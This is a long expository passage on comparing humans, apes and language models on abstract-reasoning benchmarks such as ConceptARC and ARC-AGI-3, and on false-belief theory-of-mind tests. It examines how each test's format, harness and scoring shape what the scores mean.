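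An order among the symbols can be part of the puzzle. In the same 2023 study that tested GPT-3 on letter analogies, Webb and colleagues gave it a digit version of Raven's matrices. Where one of Raven's rows might show a shape growing from left to right, a row of digits might run 1, 2, 3, and that order is the intended rule. Students took the digit version too, and GPT-3 scored higher on average, so the format does not explain the difference. But neither the students nor GPT-3 had to work out which features of a drawing matter, which is arguably part of what makes Raven's puzzles hard. The result measures finding rules among symbols and doesn't show how GPT-3 would have done on Raven's pictures.

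### ConceptARC as text and as images

Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark based on ARC, in 2023. It has 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". With three guesses per task, people solved 91% of them, and GPT-4 solved at most 25% of the text versions.

One objection was that people had seen pictures while GPT-4 had read numbers. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, therefore gave images of 48 very easy tasks to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures. They had it describe its answers in words because it could not reliably translate a grid into numbers. GPT-4V did worse on images than GPT-4 had on text, solving 25% of the tasks compared with 69%. People had solved 95%.

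*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, using three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model attempted all 480 tasks once in each format, both with and without the option to run Python code. The human results came from Moskvichev's study, in which people looked at pictures and drew their answers with an editing tool. These are the shares of correct answers, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

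| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | Not tested | 73.0% | Not tested |

The human score is lower than the earlier 91% because it counts only first attempts. o3 did slightly better on the text versions than people did on the images, but without Python every model solved less than 6% of the image versions.

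Part of this comes from how the models had to answer. They answered in numbers even when the task was a picture, so they had to translate colours into codes, which people did not have to do. Claude also lost points for stray brackets or commas in correct grids. When Beger and colleagues accepted these grids, its score on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost the same as the human score.

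Python helped o3 most when the puzzles were images, probably because o3 could run image-processing code to recover the cells, and so do part of the conversion to text itself.

These image scores don't show how well current models perform. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That suggests much better vision, but it doesn't show how much of the gap on ConceptARC remains, because a player who misreads the screen can look again after the next move, while one wrong cell makes a ConceptARC answer wrong.

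### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues also had the models state the rule behind each answer. They sorted the rules into three groups: rules that captured the intended concept, rules that fitted the examples without capturing it, and rules that did not fit the examples. Four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on about 85% of the rules on average.

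In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Working from text, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes from fewest cells to most, breaking ties by colour code, and then removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

The invented grid above shows how such a rule can succeed and then fail. The red bar has two cells and comes first. The two squares have four cells each, but blue is coded as 1 and green as 3, so the blue square comes second. Gemini's rule removes the bar and the blue square and keeps the green square in the middle, which is correct. If the squares swap colours, the puzzle is the same for a person, and the middle square, now blue, should stay. But Gemini's rule still puts blue before green, so it removes the middle square and keeps the bottom one.

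With Python available, about 27% of o3's correct answers on text came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's. The share for people was about 7%, but it could well be higher, because Beger and colleagues had no usable rule for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rested on unintended or wrong rules, which is unlikely, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's.

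Unintended rules were most common in tasks about which of several overlapping shapes lies on top, where they made up 71% of the models' text rules that fitted the examples. A person looking at the picture sees which shape is underneath. In one of these tasks, Claude instead identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest fraction of the rectangle around it. This can work, since a partly covered shape has cells missing, but it will fail when the bottom shape is dense or the top one is full of holes.

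The models' strengths also differed from people's. When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use Python, it solved 80% of the counting tasks, while people working from pictures solved 61%. On tasks that required removing stray cells from a pattern, o3 solved 47% and people solved 89%. Beger and colleagues suggest that the size of the answer matters, because counting tasks often need only a short row of cells, while removing stray cells requires copying out most of the grid. If so, some of the difference reflects how hard it is to write out a grid rather than how well the solver understands the concept.

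A stated rule does not prove how a model reached its answer. The rule matched the accompanying grid in more than 90% of cases, but when the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same category every time on only about 55% of the tasks. The category percentages therefore describe a model's tendencies across many tasks better than its method on any one task.

On images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but solved only 29.2%. In about half the cases where it found the intended rule, it produced the wrong grid. Beger and colleagues found signs of misperception, such as a wrong grid size or a shape slightly out of place, in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's.

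The published percentages imply that o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of the tasks when they were presented as text. The gap between text and images was therefore 46 percentage points for correct answers but only 17 for stating the intended rule. Misreading the examples may also account for some of those 17 points, because a model that misreads the grids will look for the wrong rule.

### Digits as a learned code

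A model may also have learned ARC's colour code in training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions based on the puzzles, found that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or said which colour each number stood for. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. It adds that a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on them, leaving it little to work out during the test.

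Beger and colleagues tested whether the digits used to encode ARC puzzles as text affected scores by replacing them with symbols such as ! and ?. In two runs on public ARC tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% with digits but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, its average fell from 23% to 15%. They conclude that the model had adapted to the digit code through training on ARC, so its usual scores overstate how well it handles unfamiliar puzzles.

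The symbols may also have been harder to read. A language model's tokens sometimes combine several punctuation marks, which could obscure the boundaries between cells. Shuffling the digits between tasks would be a better control, because it would break the learned code without introducing unfamiliar symbols. Green might be 7 in one task and 0 in the next.

### The missing human condition

Beger and colleagues have results for models on text, models on images and people on images. They acknowledge that nobody gave people the text version. Without that condition, the study can't separate the effect of the format from the difference between people and models.

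If people who saw only numbers also started sorting shapes by colour code, the shortcut would come mainly from the format, but if they kept looking for shapes, the difference would come from the solvers. The study's comparison of vocabulary has the same problem. People's rules more often contained words such as "object" and "square", and models' rules more often contained "cell", "row" and "value", but anyone working from a table of numbers might talk about rows and values.

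Beger and colleagues reply that they were challenging others who had treated high scores on the text version as evidence that models use the abstractions ARC was designed to test. The unintended rules, they argue, are enough to undermine that inference. This is a good reply, but the missing condition matters for their other conclusion, that models are "substantially more likely than humans to miss intended abstractions".

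### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces single puzzles with short games. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation wants the games to measure four abilities: exploring, modelling how a game works, setting goals, and making and carrying out plans.

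The scorer grades each level by dividing a human baseline by the player's number of actions and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed to finish or that it finished but took many more actions than the baseline.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models, and the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% is not an average score. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

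### What the test setups changed

People saw the games as pictures, and the models received each screen as text. One screen contains 4,096 cells, so a model's record of a game soon becomes very long.

The original test setup was deliberately plain, with no tools and the same short prompt for every model. OpenAI found two problems with it when examining how GPT-5.6 Sol played. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. That limit holds about 42 screens at one character per cell, and a single level can take 50 actions.

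OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With these settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

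ARC Prize has since defined two setups and reports their results separately. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward any notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it can also use its developer's methods for managing memory, including retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the model's scores on non-public games in both setups.

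| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made little difference with the adapter but a large one in the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the setup keeps.

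Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a provider adapter in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup.

The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, just below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. But in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz reports that Fable scored 79% on the standard setup, well ahead of Astra.

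### Accommodation or modification

Designers of human tests have long faced the same question when they change a test for someone with a disability. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish, distinguish between accommodations and modifications. An accommodation removes an obstacle without changing the construct (what the test is meant to measure), so testers can still compare the scores with ordinary ones. A modification changes the construct. Reading the questions aloud is usually an accommodation in a mathematics test, but it is a modification in a reading test because the person reading aloud does some of the reading that the test is meant to measure.

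Whether turning ARC's pictures into numbers is an accommodation depends on what the puzzles are meant to measure. If they are meant to measure finding a rule once the cells are known, the numbers help a model with poor vision as large print helps a pupil. But Chollet's list of basic knowledge includes seeing a scene as a set of objects. The numbers change that part of the task and perhaps make it harder, and the order of the codes adds another way to reach the answer. If the puzzles are also meant to measure seeing objects, the conversion is a modification, and a high score on the text version should not count as a score on the visual puzzle.

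Letting a model keep its reasoning between moves is more plausibly an accommodation. People who played ARC-AGI-3 remembered their thinking from the previous move, and none of the four abilities involves doing without that memory. The same applies to compaction, as long as the model itself decides what goes into the summary. The Provider Adapter harness is therefore the fairer of ARC Prize's two setups for comparing models with people.

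ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models through the same minimal interface, and expects that a future general intelligence would succeed with it. Under this harness, a model's thoughts are erased after every move and it has only its notes to go on, so deciding what to write down becomes part of the test. This is reasonable to measure, but the human baseline is not comparable because no human tester played under the same restriction. People might do badly under it too.

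Setups written specially for the games are harder to defend as accommodations. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model run Python code to search its record of the game. With this setup, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such setups do not transfer to unfamiliar games, and that the ordinary text format did not hold the models back.

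The Duke result supports the first conclusion better than the second. It shows that Claude could use the text of the screens, but the Duke setup also gave Claude a much better way to look up what had happened earlier, which may explain its success. OpenAI's experiment later showed how much a poor memory could lower a score.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues go further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their setup, Schema, has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it reached 98.98% on the public games. Schema does not give away the answers, since the model still has to discover the rules. But it is closer to a modification, because people have told the model how to model the game, which is one of the four abilities the test is meant to measure.

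The same strategy would be better evidence about a model if the model had thought of it. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a setup where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. A fair human baseline for PRO-LONG would require people who can program and have the same tools.

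## The false-belief test in children, apes and language models

The false-belief test is the best-known test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. Over four decades it has taken the form of a puppet show, a silent film, a guessing game and a page of text. Psychologists have changed it even more drastically than computer scientists have changed ARC.

The false-belief test goes back to 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that a convincing test would need someone who is wrong about the facts. An observer who knows where a man's lunch is can predict where he will go to get it without thinking about his mind, but that prediction will be wrong if the man is mistaken about where it is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists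 answered no and set the question aside, and child psychologists took it up.

### Stories for children

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate away and goes out to play. While he is gone, his mother moves it. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for it. They heard two stories of this kind and passed only if they were right both times. None of the children aged three to four passed, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

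Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the story for autistic children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and a doll called Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asked where Sally would look for the marble (the belief question) and, as controls, where it really was and where it had been at the beginning. Every child got the control questions right. On the belief question, 23 of 27 non-autistic preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. The autistic children had a higher average verbal mental age than the other groups, so poor language skills are an unlikely explanation.

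The control questions do not cover everything the task demands. Bloom and German (2000) note that the child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the move, and remember both the old place and the new one. A better control has the same demands but involves no beliefs. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes one that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a photograph before Anne moves the object, and the child has to say where the object will be in the picture. Three-year-olds find this at least as hard as the belief question, so their failures on the belief question may have little to do with beliefs. Autistic children usually do well on the photograph task, so the story's complexity is a less likely reason for their failures on the belief question. But Zimmer notes in a 2025 doctoral thesis that in every study some autistic children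 passed the belief test, and that autistic adults generally do as well as other adults on such tests.

A child might also pass with a cruder rule, such as "people who miss something get it wrong". To check for this, researchers use true-belief versions, in which the character knows where the object is. Many children who pass the false-belief test fail the true-belief versions. When Sally has watched the marble move, the answer is so obvious that a child may wonder why an adult is asking. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) found that the difficulty disappeared after some changes to the task, and concluded that the children did understand belief.

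### Looking instead of answering

Infants can't answer questions, so Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) measured how long 15-month-olds looked at a scene. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. In some conditions the toy then moved without her seeing. When she came back and reached for a box, the infants looked longer if her reach didn't match where she should have thought the toy was, as though it surprised them. This kind of test compares groups of infants, so it doesn't give any one infant a pass or a fail.

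Victoria Southgate and colleagues (2007) recorded where two-year-olds looked before anyone acted. In their films, a woman sits behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet hides a ball in one box, a light and a sound come on, and the woman reaches through the window above that box. After two such trials, the child sees one of two test films.

In the first film, the puppet moves the ball from the left box to the right while the woman watches. She then turns away and the puppet takes the ball out of the scene, so she should expect it on the right. In the second film, she turns away while the ball is still on the left, and the puppet moves it to the right before taking it away, so she should expect it on the left. A child who just looks at the last place the ball was will be correct in the first film and wrong in the second. Because the ball is gone, its real location can't attract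 the child's eyes. Of the 20 children in the analysis, 17 looked first at the correct side.

In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 160 two-year-olds. Their team included two of the original researchers. As in the original, they analysed only children who had looked at the correct side in the second practice trial, where the woman knew where the ball was. Of the 90 children with usable data, 49 passed this practice trial, when about 45 would have passed by looking at random. Only 22 of those 49 were correct in the test film, when random looking would have given 24 or 25.

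So the films did not get children to predict the woman's action even when her belief was true. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the method can't measure false-belief understanding at this age, and that their results give no evidence about whether two-year-olds have it. Other teams have failed to reproduce the effect in older children and even in adults, who do understand false beliefs.

ManyBabies, a collaboration of hundreds of infant laboratories, then designed new films to test a simpler contrast. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025), participants watched one animated character chase another until the second hid behind one of two exits. The chaser either knew where the other was hiding or did not. The 703 adults looked towards the hiding place more when the chaser knew. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months,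 looked towards it in both conditions, but more when the chaser did not know.

The toddlers had predicted the chaser's goal in simpler films, so this time the method did elicit predictions. Zimmer, who worked on the study, suspects that the films' timing or difficulty obscured the toddlers' understanding, because other research has found that children of this age are sensitive to what people know. That explanation is plausible but needs its own test. The study did not include false beliefs, so it can't directly confirm or refute the 2007 result. But it weakens the case for using toddlers' looks to measure beliefs, since the same looks failed to show the simpler distinction. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, add that larger samples can't show whether a longer look means surprise, interest or confusion.

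### Choices and films for apes

Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (1999) built a nonverbal false-belief test for children and apes. One experimenter hides a reward in one of two identical containers, and a second, who has watched, marks the right one to help the subject. In the crucial trials, the helper leaves, the first experimenter swaps the containers, and the helper returns and marks the wrong one. The subject has to choose the other. Most five-year-olds did this, and children's results closely matched their results on a verbal false-belief test. None of the apes succeeded, although they passed control trials for the separate parts of the task.

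Apes may expect little help from people, so Carla Krachun and colleagues (2009) replaced the helper with a competitor who reached for the wrong container. Five-year-olds passed, but chimpanzees and bonobos failed again. In one of the two versions, however, the apes looked at the other container more often when the competitor was mistaken than when she was not.

Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) then adapted Southgate's design for chimpanzees, bonobos and orang-utans, tracking the apes' eye movements while they drank juice. To hold the apes' attention, the researchers filmed a fight between a man and a person in an ape costume. In the first story, the costumed character hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The character leaves while the man is away fetching a stick, and the man then returns to strike one of the haystacks. Of the 30 apes that looked at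 either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man should have expected his opponent. In the second story, about a stolen stone hidden in a box, 17 of 22 looked first at the box where the man should have expected the stone. Guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as the first about 10% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second less than 2% of the time.

Cecilia Heyes objected that the apes might not have been thinking about beliefs. She suggested they might instead have been submentalizing, which *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* explains as using general processes of attention and memory that imitate mindreading. For instance, the man's green shirt might have reminded the apes where things were when they last saw that patch of colour. In 2017, Krupenye and colleagues replaced the characters with moving shapes, and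 the apes no longer looked at the predicted side. This result counts against Heyes's explanation, although the apes may also have found the shapes dull.

### The logical problem

Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues raised a deeper objection, which the philosopher Robert Lurz named the logical problem. An ape can't observe a belief, so if it attributes one to the man, it must rely on something it can observe, such as that he was facing the haystack when his opponent went in. It then uses the belief to predict where he will strike. But an ape could also learn to predict this directly from what it observed, with a rule such as "people search where they were last facing the thing". An ape that attributes beliefs and an ape that follows the rule start from the same cues, so they will make the same predictions.

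Most controls don't help distinguish mindreading from following behavioural rules. A new control can exclude one rule, but another rule can always use the cues that a mindreader would use in the new situation.

One reply is that a mindreader needs fewer rules. Suppose there are four cues that someone has seen an object, such as facing it or touching it, and five actions people take as a result. An ape that links each cue directly to each action needs 4 × 5 = 20 rules. An ape that links all the cues to one internal state, and that state to all the actions, needs 4 + 5 = 9. If the second ape learns a new cue, it should also be able to apply it to all five actions at once, whereas the first would have to learn five new rules. This difference makes the hypotheses testable in principle, but nobody knows how many such rules an ape could inherit or learn from a lifetime of watching others.

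### Goggles and barriers

Heyes proposed a more direct test in 1998, and Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later developed it. The subject tries on two pairs of goggles that differ on the outside only in colour. The wearer can see through one pair but not the other. The subject then watches someone else put on a pair. It has never seen how people behave in these goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about that. It has to use its own experience to work out what the other person can see.

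Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2011) used blindfolds to test false-belief understanding in 18-month-olds. Some infants first wore an opaque blindfold, while others wore one that looked the same but let them see through it. All of them then watched a film in which a woman wears the blindfold while a puppet moves a toy. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked where the woman would falsely expect the toy to be.

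Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea for apes with a barrier that looks opaque from a distance. One group of apes learned that it was also opaque up close, and the other learned that they could see through it. Both groups then watched a film in which a man goes behind the barrier while someone moves his object and then takes it away. The apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look where the man had last seen the object. The others showed no such preference, presumably because they thought he had seen it being taken away.

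The two groups saw the same film, so no rule about the visible movements in it can explain the difference. Critics can still describe the apes' experience without mentioning sight. Lurz suggests that an ape could learn that a barrier interrupts the line between a face and an object, and apply a rule about such lines to the man. Kristin Andrews has made a similar objection to the goggles, since a subject wearing them also learns what it can and can't *do*. These replies have become less convincing as the apes' supposed rules have become more abstract. If an ape knows a state from its own experience, ascribes it to others and uses it to predict what they will do, that state is quite close to seeing.

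The barrier test is better evidence that apes understand seeing than that they understand belief. Even if an ape works out that the man couldn't see, it can correctly predict where he will search by applying the rule that people search where they last saw a thing, without any idea that he believes something false. Marta Halina (2015) argues that this problem isn't special to animals, because evidence never completely determines a theory, in children or anywhere else. That is a good reason not to demand proof, but children have at least one advantage here, because they can explain that Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is still there.

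The films also have the same weaknesses as Southgate's method. The results with apes are more encouraging than the replications with toddlers, but they come from closely connected teams. If the method is unreliable in human adults, independent replications with apes matter more than another refinement of the barrier.

### Written stories for language models

The text version of the test looks like a return to Wimmer and Perner's. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The best-known result, as *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports, is that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about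 as many as six-year-olds.

The comparison with six-year-olds is loose because GPT-4 was scored more strictly in one respect. It solved a task only if it got all eight versions right, whereas studies of children usually score one or two stories, with no such requirement. If a model's errors on the eight versions were independent, it would have to get 96.5% of them right to solve 75% of the tasks.

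Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 with small changes to the stories. In one of Kosinski's tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave the same answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as a possible excuse, that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. But the altered story states that "you can see what is inside", so the model didn't need visual experience to answer correctly.

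James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a battery of tests to people and models. GPT-4 did as well as people on the standard false-belief stories. People also did worse on altered stories like Ullman's, though Hu and colleagues note that the models' scores fell further. The alterations had therefore made the task harder in some general way, whatever else they revealed about the models. In 2025, Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for stories that models would get wrong. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on them was 9%. That figure shows that such stories exist, but it does not estimate how often a model fails, because the program chose the stories for their difficulty.

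Hu and colleagues think the dispute has lasted because some people take "having theory of mind" to mean giving the answers that people give, while others take it to mean reaching those answers by the same computation. Results like Kosinski's support the claim that language models have theory of mind in the first sense, and results like Ullman's count against their having it in the second, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues prefer the second meaning because a program can pass a test without having the capacity the test is meant to measure.

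They also describe how putting a scene into writing changes what people infer from it. Someone watching a puppet show decides what to attend to, but a reader assumes that a writer mentions things for a reason. Suppose the story of the transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in it. Nobody watching Sam would think about this, but to a reader it suggests that she has to rely on the label. One published test item says that a label "confusingly" gives the wrong contents, which hints at a mistaken character before the story introduces one.

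Changing the question from "Where will Maxi look?" to "What does Maxi think?" can shift scores even if the story stays the same. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 openly available models on 192 short passages about an object that someone moves. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence, either "John thinks the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the...", and the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the old and new places. People and models both leaned more towards the old place after "thinks", perhaps because speakers often use the word when they doubt the belief they are reporting. The effect in people was about as large as the average effect in the models.

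Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to what John had actually seen, and the effect was larger in people than in any of the models. The best model chose the right place 74.5% of the time, and people 82.7%. The models were fairly small and the study left out the leading commercial ones, so it is better evidence about what can be learned from patterns in text than about the current state of AI. Wrong answers also don't necessarily show that the ability is missing. The adults got almost a fifth of the items wrong, but they had presumably not lost an ability that most of them had at six, and were more likely not paying attention.

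### From telling to acting

A subject who can track what another agent believes should be able to use that knowledge. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, therefore made the model a player in a written game. Players in a room see objects put into containers, and some players leave and miss later changes. At the end, the experimenter announces which player must name the contents of one container, which earns a point for that player's team. Before that player answers, the model can pass, or it can give up half a point to tell or ask a player something.

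Suppose the model's teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves, and an opponent then swaps it for a ball. If the teammate will have to name what is in the bag, the model should tell him about the ball. If the teammate's belief is still true, because nobody changed the contents or somebody changed them back, the model should pass and keep the half point it would lose by telling him. A model that always tells or always passes scores 50%.

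Ackerman first had the models act without writing out any reasoning. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the game's tasks. A group of models with at least partial success averaged 64.3% on the task just described. But when Ackerman asked six such models to say what a mistaken teammate believed was in the container in the same kind of scenario, they were right 99.7% of the time. Scores on the task rose to 97.4% when the prompt listed what each player knew and believed, so the lower scores were not due to the models not knowing how to play.

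This gap arises partly because the two tests covered different beliefs. The verbal question was about teammates with false beliefs, while the game also included teammates with true beliefs, and the models' typical mistake was to tell people things they already knew. A model could answer the verbal question with the rule that someone who has been away will name the old object. In the game, relying on that rule leads to mistakes when the old object is back in the container. Asking about true beliefs in words as well would have helped show how much of the gap comes from having to act.

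Some results suggest that the better models follow what others know. Adding irrelevant events to a scenario hardly affected their scores, but adding more changes in who knew what lowered them. These models did badly at realising that they themselves had been out of the room and might have missed something. When models could reason in writing, the best ones did almost perfectly on all the tasks, including that one. Ten people whom Ackerman recruited from groups interested in AI safety also did well throughout, but Ackerman uses their results only to show that the game is playable.

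Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play against an opponent that adapts. In one game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it scored higher than people by adjusting how many steps ahead it reasoned. People had only three or four seconds per choice and, as in the n-back task, had to remember what the models could reread, so GPT-5's higher score may partly reflect the format.

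The opponent in both games was a computer algorithm with no beliefs, although the people had been told that they were playing a person. A player could do well either by treating it as someone with expectations or by finding the pattern in its choices, and the payoffs alone would not show which method the player had used. This is the same logical problem, but here the behaviour reader has the more accurate picture of the opponent.

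### What each version changed

| Version | What the subject receives | Response | Instructions | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxi, Sally and Anne | A story acted out or told | Pointing or speaking | A spoken question | Choosing the old place |
| Onishi and Baillargeon | A live scene | Looking | None | Longer looks at an action that doesn't fit the belief |
| Southgate | A film, with the object gone at the end | Looking | None | First look at the place the agent should expect |
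| Call and Tomasello | A live hiding game | Choosing a container | Practice trials | Finding the reward |
| Krupenye, Kano | A film of a conflict | Looking | None | First look, as in Southgate's study |
| Kosinski | A written story | Completing a sentence | The text itself | All eight versions correct |
| Ackerman | A written scenario | Asking, telling or passing | Written rules | The action that best serves the team |

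In all seven tests, someone's information goes out of date and the subject has to respond to the old information. Every other feature changes at least once. Their shared name, "false-belief test", is therefore no evidence that their scores mean the same thing, and each link between them needs its own evidence.

Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review many studies in which infants seem to reason about false beliefs. They argue that infants already have this capacity and that spoken tests hide it by adding extra demands, such as holding back the object's real location when someone asks where it is. In support of this, Setoh and colleagues (2016) reported that two-and-a-half-year-olds passed a spoken test in which the object had left the scene, after practising similar questions.

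Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) distinguish a practical understanding of belief, which shows in how children deal with others, from a theoretical one, which they can later put into words. Clements and Perner (1994) found that many three-year-olds look at the right place while naming the wrong one. The spoken answer might require more effort, or it might require a different kind of understanding. Looking tests also don't agree well with each other, which is a stronger reason for doubt. Dörrenberg and colleagues (2018) gave two-year-olds several nonverbal tests and found almost no relation between the results.

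Unreliable tests would also produce weak correlations. The correlation between two tests can't normally exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a spoken test has a reliability of 0.8 and a looking test only 0.2, their scores would correlate at no more than √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, even if both measured the same capacity. So the weak correlations do not prove that there are two capacities, but they do mean that nobody has shown that a toddler's first look measures what a four-year-old's answer measures. The failed replications make it unwise to assume that it does.

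The hiding game is better supported as a test of false-belief understanding, because children's results on it matched their spoken answers. Apes fail the hiding game but pass the film version, which has no comparable link to spoken answers. Saying that apes have passed the test that four-year-olds pass therefore takes a score from one version and interprets it using evidence from the other. The results support a narrower but still interesting claim, that some apes anticipate where a person will search based on what that person could see, and use their own experience to judge what the person could see.

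A child watching Sally has to notice that she is gone and that this matters. A language model reads a short text whose writer has already noticed both and included little else. When a model answers without reasoning first, the results of Ackerman's game are good evidence that completing the story correctly doesn't guarantee beliefs that the model can act on. For models that reason first, the gap between completing the story and acting in the game is small or absent, and it is reasonable to treat the story and the game as measuring something in common. But the game is also written, so these results don't show whether the same models could follow who has seen what in a film, where nobody has selected the relevant events.

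### One capacity or several

The best argument for a single capacity is that one idea explains many results. Children, apes and models all have to keep a record of what someone has witnessed, separate from their own record of the facts, and the tests differ in how hard that record is to build and use. On this view, apes that look to the correct place but choose wrongly have the record but can't use it to make a choice. Models that answer correctly but act wrongly have a similar problem, which writing things down reduces.

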